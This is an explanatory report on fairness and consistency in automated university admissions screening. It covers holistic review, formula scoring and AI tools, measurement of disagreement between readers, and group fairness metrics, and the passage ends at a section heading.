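# Fairness and Consistency in Automated University Admissions Screening

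## How are university applications screened, and what part do algorithms play?

Automated admissions screening is the use of formulas, statistical models or language models to sort, score or summarise university applications. The simplest tools are points formulas that add up exam results. Newer tools learn from earlier applications, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, can read an essay and return a score or a summary. Most universities that publicly describe their systems say staff still make the final decisions. But a tool can still affect who gets in by changing which files staff read first and what they see beside each file. Research on these tools mostly concerns fairness between groups of applicants and consistency between similar applicants.

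Screening matters most where places are scarce, which is less common than public debate suggests. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, notes that most American colleges accept most of their applicants. In 2019, the three most competitive categories in a standard college guide accounted for 21% of colleges and 11% of enrolments.

### Holistic review and admission by formula

Nearly all selective American colleges use some form of holistic review. Their staff judge the whole application, including grades, essays, recommendation letters, activities and the applicant's circumstances, instead of applying a fixed formula. Colleges differ in how they weigh these elements and in how much they consider the opportunities an applicant's school offered when they judge the applicant's record.

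Other countries leave less to judgement. In China, the score on the national entrance examination, the gaokao, determines who gets most university places. Irish universities convert school-leaving results into points, which applicants can add up themselves, and fill most courses from the highest total downwards.

US colleges use both approaches, often within one institution. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test, asked admissions leaders how they had reviewed applicants in the 2024–25 cycle. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88% of colleges used holistic review for at least some applicants, 38% used an institutional formula and 35% guaranteed places to applicants who met criteria set by a state or university system. Colleges that mixed methods usually chose which one to use for each applicant based on grades or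 class rank. Among highly selective colleges, only 14% used a formula and 3% guaranteed places.

The components of holistic review tend to favour applicants from privileged backgrounds, and many of its critics consider formulas fairer. But Klasik finds that policies that consider only academic factors admit students who earn less in the long run. Klasik also finds that lotteries, fixed formulas and percent plans (which guarantee places to the top share of each high school's class) produce less racially diverse classes than holistic review does.

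### One application, from submission to offer

The University of Oxford publishes enough about its medical course for readers to follow an application from start to finish. Its *A100 Medicine* reports that 1,156 people applied in the 2025 round.

Staff first check that an application is complete and the applicant is eligible. Of the 1,156 applicants, 1,087 sat the UCAT, an aptitude test for medical applicants. Sixty did not meet the entry requirements because they were too young, lacked the qualifications or had not explained a resit. After withdrawals, 1,026 remained. A larger share of applicants fail this check on Oxford's smaller course for graduates. The University of Oxford's *Graduate-Entry Medicine (A101) Report on Admissions 2025 (2026 entry)* (2026) records 302 applications, 24 of them without the university's own form, and 68 applicants who did not meet the published criteria.

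The academic rating comes next, and Oxford calculates it with a formula. According to the university's guidance to applicants, the formula takes the number and proportion of top grades at GCSE, the exams English pupils sit at about 16, and relates them to the results of everyone at the same school. It then puts this measure and the UCAT score on a common scale and ranks applicants by their sum, giving each equal weight. If an applicant has no usable GCSE record, the formula counts the scaled UCAT score twice. Neither measure has a cut-off, since a strong result on one can make up for a weaker result on the other.

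Many courses also have people rate the written part of an application. According to the University of Oxford's *Graduate Entry Medicine Admissions Feedback* (2025), a college tutor and a faculty member each reviewed the form independently, without knowing which college the applicant had chosen. The university then combined their scores with the applicant's UCAT decile (the tenth of the field in which the applicant's result fell). In the United States, 95% of highly selective colleges require or recommend an essay.

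The shortlist for undergraduate medicine starts with a formula that ranks applicants. Tutors then review everyone the formula left out, looking for people whose potential their ranking understates. A committee considers the tutors' nominees together with the 80 applicants just below the cutoff. In 2025, this review by tutors and the committee added 80 of the roughly 425 people on the shortlist, nearly a fifth.

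Two colleges interview each shortlisted applicant, and the interviewers do not see the UCAT score. Each college ranks the applicants it interviewed, then learns the other college's ranking and the UCAT score before submitting a final ranking. The colleges made 175 offers in the 2025 round. American colleges more often decide from the application file alone, and half of those in the College Board survey do not use interviews.

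### Four kinds of tool

A model that learns from past cases needs a label for each case, which is the outcome it is trained to predict. Two tools trained on different labels can therefore measure different things from the same application.

| Tool | Input | Output | Label | Stage and role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points formula | Grades and test scores, sometimes adjusted for school | Total or rank | None; people set the weights | Academic rating and shortlist; ranks, sometimes decides |
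| Model of past decisions | Academic record and other application data | Probability of admission | Earlier decisions to admit or reject | Before or during reading; orders files or flags them |
| Model of later success | Application data, matched to earlier students' results | Predicted grade or chance of graduating | First-year grade, graduation | Before the offer; ranks or flags |
| Language model | Essays, letters, transcripts | Score, summary or reasons | Human readers' scores, or none if the model follows written instructions | Essay rating and file reading; checks a human score or flags details |

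Law schools have long used something close to the first kind. According to Lowry, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions*, many of them sort applicants into presumptive "admit" and "deny" piles, largely on credentials. For the second kind, Lowry explains, developers give a model data on past applicants, including who was admitted. The model identifies what the admitted applicants had in common and favours new applicants who resemble them. Lowry sees no reason to expect an unbiased model if the past decisions were biased.

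A highly selective American university uses the best-described model of past admissions decisions. It introduced the model for the 2021–22 cycle, when many applicants no longer sent test scores (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). The model estimates each applicant's probability of admission, which officers see as a decile from 1 to 10 beside the file. They can use it to read high-scoring applications earlier or to notice a strong one that might otherwise get little attention. The score does not automatically admit, reject or reroute any applicant.

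There is little public evidence on models that predict applicants' later success. Diane Gayeski, a professor and higher education adviser, says in *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024* that many colleges subscribe to services that analyse past classes of students, and use the results to score applicants on how likely they are to succeed and how much financial aid they will need. Gayeski names no service and gives no accuracy figures.

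Language models are used for the widest range of tasks. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reported that Virginia Tech uses one to confirm a human reader's essay score, while the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill draws "data points" from essays and transcripts. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and letters that would alert officers to an illness or a death in the family. At Caltech, a chatbot interviews applicants about research they have submitted, and faculty review the video. Georgia Tech's tool reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff do not have to type in each course, a clerical task that involves no rating.

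Admissions staff care a good deal about where in this range a tool falls. In *The Algorithm at the Gate*, Gooch and Haviland (2026) asked roughly 140 members of an association for graduate admissions professionals to rate uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Using AI for a first-pass evaluation, followed by human evaluation, averaged 2.89. Using it to judge overall quality with no further human evaluation averaged 1.54, the lowest of any use listed.

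### Why universities adopt these tools, and how many have

The main pressure on admissions screening is the volume of applications. Common App is a non-profit platform that lets students apply to many colleges with one form. In *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) count 10,786,782 first-year applications for the season, 6% more than a year earlier and 154% more than in 2016–17. A lower figure of 9.4 million also circulates, but it only covers applications up to 1 March, and the season lasts until 31 July, according to Higher Ed Dive.

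Part of the ten-year rise reflects colleges joining the platform, whose membership grew from 701 to 1,146. But applications to the average member also rose, from about 6,100 in 2016–17 to roughly 9,400 in 2025–26. Much of this increase comes from students applying to more colleges. Applications per applicant rose 49% over the decade, to 7.06. Virginia Tech had 57,622 applications for 7,000 places in a single year. Test-optional policies made sorting harder because they brought in more applications and took away a score that staff could use. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) adds tight funding to these pressures.

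Many colleges are short of students, and *With students scarce, college admissions offices get friendlier, less intimidating* (Marcus, 2026) describes some that are making it easier to apply. A college that wants nearly everyone who applies may well want a chatbot, but it has little need to rank applicants.

The share of universities that use AI to evaluate applicants is less certain than news coverage implies. The usual estimate, about half, comes from a survey that the college-comparison website Intelligent commissioned in September 2023 and published in *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*. Lowry repeats the figure, and Lee and colleagues also give "roughly half". The survey drew 399 people from an online panel who said they worked in education and were very knowledgeable about their school's admissions. Of these, 21% worked at private high schools. The published method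 describes no check on respondents' claims and no safeguard against several people answering for the same institution. Among respondents whose schools used AI, 87% said that it sometimes or always made the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with what universities have disclosed since.

The College Board survey is better evidence, because it went to admissions leaders at about 2,800 named institutions in July 2025. Bloem and colleagues found that 33% of colleges used AI chatbots and 18% used AI for recruitment. Only 5% used it to sort and process applicants or materials for review, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. Many more colleges were considering AI for the last two tasks, 19% for analysis and 16% for scoring.

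These figures are limited because only 345 institutions replied, and between 262 and 277 answered the questions on AI, so the 1% amounts to about three colleges. Institutions wary of criticism may not have answered. The survey also predates the autumn of 2025, when Virginia Tech and Caltech began using their tools. In September 2026, the US House Committee on Education and Workforce was still asking federal auditors how widespread the practice was. Even if few colleges use AI, algorithms in general could still play a large role. Far more colleges use a formula for some applicants (38%) than use AI to read or sort applications, and a formula can have more influence on a decision than an advisory score does.

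### Bias, noise and the missing right answer

Supporters of these tools often argue that they are consistent, while opponents often argue that they discriminate. The first argument concerns noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, whether or not those judgements are right on average. The second concerns bias, which is error or disadvantage that runs in one direction, for example against one group of applicants.

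Suppose four applicants all deserve 7 out of 10, two from famous schools and two from obscure ones. Readers A and B both give 7 to the applicants from famous schools and 5 to the others, so they agree on every file but undervalue applicants from obscure schools. Within each pair, reader C gives the first applicant 9 and the second 5, while reader D does the reverse. C and D each average 7 for both kinds of school, so neither favours a group, but they differ by four points on every application, and an applicant's chances depend on who reads the file. Averaging C's and D's scores gives everyone a 7, but averaging A's and B's still leaves the applicants from obscure schools at 5. A single model that scored every file would remove the differences between readers, but if it had learned from A and B, it would repeat their bias on every file.

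The example depends on knowing that everyone deserves a 7, but admissions offices don't know what score each applicant deserves. Lee and colleagues point out that officers are assembling a class to serve several competing goals, so their decisions are contested judgements with no objectively correct answer. Later results don't provide one either. First-year grades reflect only one of those goals, and they exist only for students who enrolled, so they can't be used to tell how rejected applicants would have done. The choice of outcome also changes which policy looks best, as Klasik's comparison of earnings and racial diversity illustrates.

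Screening is also difficult because the right decision about one applicant can depend on who else applied. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, treat admissions as a choice function, which takes the whole pool of applicants and returns the admitted group. In one of their examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it turns some violinists away and fills the spare places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits that cellist and a violinist it would have rejected, and two bassists lose their places. Three other applicants get a different result although their own files have not changed.

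Dong and colleagues prove that a model cannot represent any process with a limited number of places if it scores each applicant separately and admits everyone above a fixed threshold. A model that ranks applicants by score and admits the top q can represent such a process only if the university follows a single ranking, which the music department does not. A past rejection used as a label therefore records that someone lost out in a particular year's competition, and the same person might have won a place in another year.

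Noise in application screening is easier to measure than bias. A university can measure noise by giving the same file to two readers and comparing their scores, without knowing which score is right. To show bias, it needs a standard for what applicants should have received, and people who agree about the numbers may still disagree about that standard.

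## How much do human readers disagree, and what reduces it without AI?

People who read the same application often make different recommendations, and some of the difference has nothing to do with the applicant. A university that hopes a model will make its decisions more consistent should first find out how consistent its readers are. It should also know what cheaper remedies can achieve, such as averaging readers' scores and combining ratings by formula, which universities did long before they had AI.

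### Bias and three kinds of noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, wrote the best-known account of inconsistent judgement, the book *Noise* (2021). Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias and noise are equivalent types of error. Both contribute to the mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

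Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Mean squared error is the sum of their squares, so a university that reduces noise becomes more accurate even if its bias stays the same.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also divide noise into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with judges, insurance underwriters and radiologists. Level noise is variation in people's average judgements, as when one judge is harsher than another across all cases. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, so that two equally strict readers prefer different applicants. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same image differently on different days. The squares of these also add up:

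noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose four applicants, W, X, Y and Z, deserve 8, 7, 6 and 5 out of 10, and three readers score all of them.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Reader 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Reader 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Reader 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Average of readers | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |

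The readers' scores average 5.5, one point below what the applicants deserve, so the bias is −1 and its square is 1. Reader 1 averages one point above the group, reader 2 matches it, and reader 3 averages one point below. The squares of these gaps are 1, 0 and 1, and their mean, 2/3, is the square of the level noise.

Severity doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Reader 1 is a generous marker, but scores W and Y a point higher than generosity alone would explain, and X and Z a point lower. Reader 2's deviations are the opposite, and reader 3's are all zero. The mean square of these twelve deviations is also 2/3, which is the pattern noise squared. The parts add up to 2 1/3, the same as the average of the twelve squared errors.

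If the university sends each file to one reader and admits everyone who scores at least 6, Y gets in with reader 1 but not with reader 2 or 3.

The table doesn't show occasion noise separately because each reader scored each file only once. If reader 1 reread file Y a month later and gave it a 5, the two-point change would be occasion noise. In a single round of reading, some of what looks like a reader's stable preference may only reflect the day they read the file. The university can separate the two only by having the same readers score files again.

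### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise agreement on scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applicants:

ICC = applicant variance / (applicant variance + reader variance + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that readers give identical scores, and an ICC near 0 means that one reader's score barely predicts another's. The standard estimate for the table above, which treats the readers and applicants as samples from larger groups, is 0.38. A version that ignores differences in how harshly readers score gives 0.48. The higher figure applies if the same three people score everyone, because a harsh reader then lowers every applicant's total equally. If different people read different files, harshness affects who gets in, so the lower figure applies.

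The ICC also depends on the pool of applicants. Equally noisy readers will have a lower ICC on a shortlist than on the full pool, because shortlisted applicants differ less from one another. A university that wants to compare two groups of readers should therefore give them the same files.

For yes-or-no recommendations, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

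kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Data from an academically demanding American university show why correcting for chance agreement matters. For *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn obtained the forms two reviewers completed for each of 682 applications. The reviewers disagreed on whether to recommend admission in 119 cases, or 17%. If each reviewer had recommended half of the applicants, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.65. If each had recommended only a tenth, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.03. The real value is probably closer to 0.65, because Simonsohn's fitted model gives an average applicant slightly better than even odds of a favourable recommendation. But the second reviewer could see the first's recommendation, and reviewers working independently would probably have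 disagreed more often.

### How far readers and interviewers agree

Few universities publish figures like these. Any university that has two people score each file independently, as Oxford's graduate-entry medicine course does, could calculate an ICC every year at almost no cost.

Experiments with simulated applications show large differences between admissions officers. *Contextualizing the SAT* (Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues, 2022) asked 321 officers from selective American colleges to judge four files and reported an ICC of 0.76. Because the researchers grouped the recommendations by officer rather than by applicant, this high figure indicates disagreement, with about three-quarters of the variation in willingness to accept lying between officers. Not all of this difference is noise, since the officers applied their own colleges' criteria and the researchers had adjusted the files to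 suit each college's selectivity. Officers could also accept as many of the four applicants as they wanted, which left more room for lenient officers to differ from strict ones.

Evidence on how much readers agree about application essays is weaker, and some statistics that appear to measure this agreement do not. In the same project, seven officers rated the applicants' essays for perseverance on a six-item scale with a reliability of 0.81, but that figure measures agreement among the six items rather than among the officers.

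Medical schools have studied interviews in more detail. *An Admissions OSCE* (Kevin Eva and colleagues, 2004) tested the multiple mini-interview, a format now common in medical admissions in which applicants rotate through short interviews with different interviewers. Each of 117 applicants to McMaster University in Canada had ten interviews, and the combined score had a reliability of 0.65. Long panel interviews have a worse reputation. *So you want to revert to a lottery?*, a letter in a British Columbia medical journal, argues that personal interviews do not produce trustworthy information even when physicians conduct them. American interviewers' ratings of medical applicants have also been less reliable in the middle of the scale than at the top and bottom, so they help least with middling candidates.

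### Weather and interview order

Some researchers have looked for occasion noise by testing whether things that should not matter, such as the weather, affect decisions.

At the University of Toronto's medical school, interviewers scored 2,926 candidates between 2004 and 2009 on a scale from 0 to 20. Candidates interviewed on rainy days averaged 16.31 and those on sunny days averaged 16.49, a difference of about 1%. Roughly 100 candidates a year finished within 1% of the admission threshold, so even a small effect could change some outcomes. The candidates' demographic characteristics did not vary with the weather, which makes it less likely that stronger candidates happened to come on sunny days. But the statistical evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if weather had no effect.

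Simonsohn matched the review dates of the 682 applications to weather records. On cloudier days, reviewers gave more weight to academic ratings and less weight to social qualities such as leadership and special considerations such as athletic talent. The two reviewers of a file usually read it on different days, so Simonsohn could compare judgements of the same applicant under different cloud cover.

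An applicant's predicted chance of a favourable recommendation differed by an average of 11.9 percentage points between the clearest and the most overcast skies. The direction of the change depended on whether the applicant was stronger academically or socially. A more ordinary change in cloud cover, of one standard deviation, moved the chance by 2.7 points. Cloud cover had no effect on the overall share of applicants that reviewers recommended.

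Season is the obvious alternative explanation, since both the weather and the applicant pool change over the year. Simonsohn and a colleague later showed in a blog post, *Controlling the Weather* (Joe and Uri, 2016), that the usual remedy of adjusting for the month leaves much of the seasonal pattern in place, because the weather also changes within a month. They recommend adjusting for the average weather on each calendar date. Simonsohn had already made this adjustment in the admissions study, using four years of records, and the result barely changed.

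Later research offers less support for the idea that weather affects judgments through mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, reviews studies that found little or no effect of weather on mood, including some that used very large collections of social media posts. The methods blog Data Colada describes an Australian analysis of 90,000 observations in which weather had almost no effect on life satisfaction. It also points out that the survey covered the whole year, while the 1983 experiment behind the idea used days chosen for their likely effect on mood.

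These findings weaken the Toronto result, which depends on mood, more than Simonsohn's. Simonsohn also proposed that cloudy skies bring studying to mind directly. That explanation draws on research into priming (the influence of passing cues on behaviour), and other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the field's best-known results. Each admissions finding comes from a single institution, so neither reliably shows how much weather matters elsewhere.

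The order of interviews seems to matter more reliably. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school. Interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants on a working day and scored each from 1 to 5. When earlier applicants that day had scored higher, the next one tended to score lower. An increase of one standard deviation in the day's average so far lowered the next applicant's score by about 0.075 points. To make up for that, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school entrance test, or 23 more months of work experience.

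Simonsohn and Gino think interviewers try to keep each day's scores close to the spread they expect overall, so someone who has just praised three applicants hesitates to praise a fourth. The earlier scores did not predict the next applicant's GMAT result or experience, which suggests that the effect did not arise because weaker applicants happened to follow stronger ones. Higher earlier scores tended to be followed by lower ones for 17 of the 18 interviewers with enough data to analyse separately, and the effect grew as the day went on.

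The interview data call for some caution because the files came through Gino by email. In 2023, Simonsohn and two colleagues alleged that four of Gino's other papers contained fabricated data. Gino denies fabricating data, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Simonsohn describes the origin of the files in Many Co-Authors' *Daily Horizons* (2023), part of a project in which Gino's collaborators account for their joint work. Simonsohn found no sign of tampering, confirmed that many of the people listed had attended the school, and did not plan to retract the paper. However, the admissions office could not check the files against its old records because it no longer has access to them.

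Independent work provides better evidence of an order effect. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Jonas Radbruch and Amelie Schiprowski (2025) studied admission and hiring interviews in which candidates were assigned to interviewers and time slots almost at random. Candidates did worse when the interviewer's other candidates were strong, and the candidate immediately before them had the largest influence. Radbruch and Schiprowski attribute this to contrast with the previous candidate, which Simonsohn and Gino considered an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

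### What officers mean by holistic review

Officers may also disagree because they are trying to do different things. *What is Holistic Review in College Admissions?* (Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 311 officers at 177 selective American institutions, 95% of whom said they practised holistic review. Half of the officers used the term to mean reading every part of the file, 19% to mean considering the applicant as a unique person, and 29% to mean judging achievements in light of the applicant's family, school and circumstances.

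Officers in the last group were more likely to admit a simulated applicant of low socioeconomic status, regardless of their college's selectivity. Definitions also differed within individual offices. Of eight officers at one large public university, half described reading the whole file and half described judging it in context. An applicant there from a poor high school could have a better or worse chance depending on which officer read the file.

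*Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering* (Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that tested whether more information about an applicant's school would change decisions. All 311 admissions officers saw the parents' education and the high school's graduation rate. About half also saw details such as how many advanced courses the school offered, what share of its pupils qualified for subsidised lunches and how the applicant ranked within the school. Officers who had these details were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to recommend the low-status applicant.

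In a second experiment, reported in *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo and colleagues gave half of their 321 officers the median test scores for each applicant's school and postcode area. Officers who saw the medians were more likely to accept both the disadvantaged applicants, who had scored far above their classmates, and the advantaged ones. The researchers had expected the medians to help the disadvantaged applicants and make no difference to the advantaged ones.

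In the largest test, *Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022), admissions officers at eight universities reread 18,286 past applications, most of them borderline. A random selection came with a dashboard that rated the disadvantage of the applicant's neighbourhood and school from 1 to 100. The College Board, which employed three of the researchers, had developed the dashboard. More than 180 colleges and other organisations used it in 2020–21 under the name Landscape, and the College Board withdrew it in 2025.

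On average, the dashboard did not change how much weight readers gave to disadvantage, though the researchers report an effect of disadvantage at the colleges with the most holistic approach. The dashboard did help applicants from unfamiliar high schools who had far outscored their classmates.

Unexpectedly, even officers who reread files without the dashboard favoured disadvantaged applicants more than the original decisions had. Each extra point of disadvantage multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by 1.006 in the original decisions and by 1.011 in this rereading. Bastedo and colleagues think a short orientation had prompted the officers to notice information already in the file. But the rereading had no real consequences, so no one had to find the financial aid that admitting more low-income students would require.

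All three experiments measured how often officers recommended admission, not how closely they agreed, so they provide more evidence about bias than about noise. Better information could increase agreement if officers had been making different guesses about a school, but it could reduce agreement if some treat an applicant's circumstances as central and others as background.

### Rubrics and training

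A rubric lists the qualities readers should score and describes what each score means. It can reduce level noise, because readers who share a description of a 4 have less room to differ in severity, and pattern noise, if it fixes which qualities count. *A Promising Practice* (2020) describes American graduate programmes adopting more formal rubrics to make holistic review consistent. Adoption doesn't show that rubrics work, but a university can test one by having some readers score a sample of files with the rubric and others without it, then comparing the two ICCs. A rubric can also make readers agree on the wrong thing. For example, if it rewards a long list of activities, everyone who follows it will favour applicants who could afford them.

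Training usually means that readers score the same sample files, compare results and discuss the differences. The dashboard experiment offers some evidence that even brief instruction can change what readers notice, but it's less clear how long the change lasts once the reading season begins. At the height of the season, many American readers review more than 100 applications a week alongside their other duties. *The Surprising Factors that May Influence Holistic Admissions Decisions at Selective Colleges* (Bastedo, Bowman and Deane) reports that many applications never receive a full holistic read, and training can't help much with the parts that readers skip.

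### Averaging several readers

Averaging works even if nobody changes how they read, provided that their errors are independent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers when a single reader has reliability r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single reader's reliability is 0.5, the combined scores of two readers have a reliability of (2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and those of three have (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. Each further reader adds less, and reaching 0.9 would take nine readers.

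The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single interview from that of the total. The ten interviews at McMaster had a combined reliability of 0.65, which implies about 0.16 for each one. Those interviews were short, and each covered a different situation, so the figure doesn't apply to a long interview. But it does show that combining judgements can produce a dependable total even when each one is very unreliable.

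Averaging readers' scores does not remove a bias they share. If a university drew three readers at random from a large staff who varied as much as those in the table, averaging would cut the squared noise from 1.33 to 0.44 but leave the squared bias at 1. Averaging also works less well if readers influence each other. A second reader who can see the first recommendation may follow it, so the university pays for two readings but learns little more than it would from one. Having readers score independently costs no more than having them read in sequence. To limit the expense, a university could reserve extra readers for applicants near the threshold, where a small change in score is most likely to alter the decision.

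### Combining ratings with a formula

Readers can also rate each part of an application and combine the ratings with a formula. Psychologists call this mechanical combination, as opposed to intuitive or "clinical" combination, where a person weighs everything in their head.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared an admissions committee's ratings with formulas at the University of Oregon's doctoral programme in psychology, in work that began with *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971). The committee's average ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. A formula that imitated the committee's weights did better, at 0.25, because it applied them the same way every time. A formula that weighted the applicant's grades, test scores and undergraduate college equally reached 0.48. These correlations cover only students who enrolled.

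Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled many such comparisons in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* and found that formulas predicted academic and work outcomes better than people did, including experts who knew the organisation well. For job performance, the improvement was more than 50%.

Studies of irrelevant influences also suggest that distortion enters when people combine their impressions into one judgement. In Simonsohn's data, the first reviewer rated each applicant on sixteen attributes. Cloud cover had no detectable effect on those ratings, only on how reviewers weighed them when making a recommendation. At the business school, earlier interviews lowered the next applicant's overall score but had no clear effect on the separate scores for qualities such as communication and teamwork. A fixed formula applied to the same ratings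 would have avoided the distortion that seems to have entered at this stage, and Simonsohn recommends simple linear models for this reason. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a small effect on the separate ratings could have gone undetected.

Mechanical combination also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the weights, and a bad choice affects every applicant. The studies in its favour mostly measure success by grades or supervisors' ratings, which cover only some of what universities want. A formula can't account for an unusual circumstance unless a reader has recorded it in one of the ratings. And because it scores applicants one at a time, it can't balance a class as Dong and colleagues' music department tries to. A university could still use a formula for the initial ranking and have a committee justify each departure from that ranking in writing.

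### When disagreement reflects values

Some admissions staff would object to treating all of this variation as a defect. One experienced reader may think a university should reward the highest achievement, and another that it should reward the greatest progress from a difficult start, without either making an error. A university might deliberately hire both so that no single idea of merit decides who gets in. Using a strict rubric to make them agree would then increase consistency by suppressing one side of a reasonable argument.

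This objection is valid, but it doesn't justify leaving the outcome to chance. If only one reader scores each file, the philosophy applied to an applicant depends on how the office happened to distribute the work. A university that values both views can have both kinds of reader score every file, or it can debate the weights openly and then apply them to everyone. Some differences between officers are also hard to defend as principles. Bastedo and colleagues found that officers who worked at their own alma mater were significantly less likely to admit a low-income applicant.

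A study could separate disagreement caused by readers' values from disagreement caused by noise by having people read the same files twice. For example, 20 readers could score 100 applications, then score them again some weeks later without seeing their earlier scores. Differences between a reader's two scores can't come from stable values, so they measure occasion noise. Before the first reading, each reader would choose between pairs of invented applicants, which would show how much weight that person gives to test scores, hardship or leadership.

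The researchers could then use those weights to predict how the readers would disagree. If readers who care most about hardship consistently score disadvantaged applicants higher than their colleagues do, that part of the disagreement reflects values. If a disagreement recurred in the second reading but didn't match any priority the readers had revealed, the researchers could point out facts in the file that one reader had missed and ask both to score it again. If the gap closed, it came from an oversight, which better summaries or more time might prevent. If it remained, the readers might hold a value that the invented applicants did not capture, or the cause might be personal taste, such as a dislike of essays about sport.

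## What would make an admissions model fair?

A single model removes the differences between readers, but its scores can still put one group of applicants at a disadvantage. To check for this, a university has to decide what should be equal across groups: the share of applicants it admits, the rate of mistakes it makes, or what a score means. Researchers have defined each of these precisely, but a university usually can't satisfy all three definitions at once, for arithmetic reasons that apply to human readers as much as to models.

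### Five measures on one pool of applicants

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B apply to a university with 70 places. The university wants students who will graduate. Suppose also, unrealistically, that it can find out whether each applicant would have graduated if admitted. A model gives each applicant one of three scores as an estimate of their chance of graduating.

| | Group A | Group B |
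|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | 50 applicants, 40 would graduate | 20 applicants, 16 would graduate |
| Score 0.2 | 50 applicants, 10 would graduate | 20 applicants, 4 would graduate |
| Score 0 | none | 60 applicants, none would graduate |
| Base rate (share who would graduate) | 50% | 20% |

The university admits everyone who scores 0.8. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means an applicant would graduate, D = 1 means the university admits them, S is the score and G is the group. Each group fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to be the same in both groups.

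| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(D = 1 given G) | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | P(D = 0 given Y = 1, G) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(D = 1 given Y = 0, G) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, G) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, G) | equals s | equals s |

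The model passes on precision, calibration and false negatives. It fails on selection rates and false positives.

Equal selection rates protect a group's share of the places, and a university can check them without making predictions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the criterion as well suited to admissions and employment, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. In this pool, it would mean admitting 35 applicants from each group. Fifteen group A applicants with an 80% chance of graduating would lose their places to fifteen group B applicants with a 20% chance, and the expected number of graduates would fall from 56 to 47. The criterion also doesn't specify which 35 to choose, so a university could meet it while selecting carefully from one group and carelessly from the other.

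Equal error rates mean that applicants who would have achieved the same result are equally likely to be misjudged, whatever their group. An equal false negative rate, which researchers call equal opportunity, gives capable applicants in every group the same chance of admission. The false positive rate is harder to interpret. In criminal justice, where much of this research began, a false positive is a person whom a court wrongly treats as dangerous. In admissions, it is a person who is admitted but doesn't graduate, and the place may be a welcome chance or an expensive mistake. Applicants who wouldn't graduate are four times as likely to be admitted in group A as in group B.

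The university could equalise both error rates by also admitting 12 group B applicants who scored 0. The group's false positive rate would rise to 16/80, or 20%, and its false negative rate would not change. But none of the 12 would graduate, and precision in group B would fall to 50%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that in pretrial detention, making predictions about a group less accurate can lower its false positive rate, but the people a court then detains are not the riskiest ones.

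Calibration protects whoever interprets the score, because a 0.8 means the same thing for every group, but it does not guarantee that the model uses all the available information. If the model gave every group B applicant a score of 0.2, the group's average, the scores would still be calibrated, but the group's 20 strongest applicants would fall below the cutoff.

Equal precision protects the university's confidence in the students it admits, and those students' standing with their teachers and classmates. It does not protect strong applicants whom the university rejects. The university could admit only five of group B's 20 top scorers and still expect 80% of those five to graduate.

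Calibrated scores don't always produce equal precision across groups, because precision also depends on how far above the cutoff each group's successful applicants score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the scores are calibrated by construction and both groups have a cutoff of 0.5, but precision is 73.1% in one group and 68.5% in the other.

### Why the measures conflict

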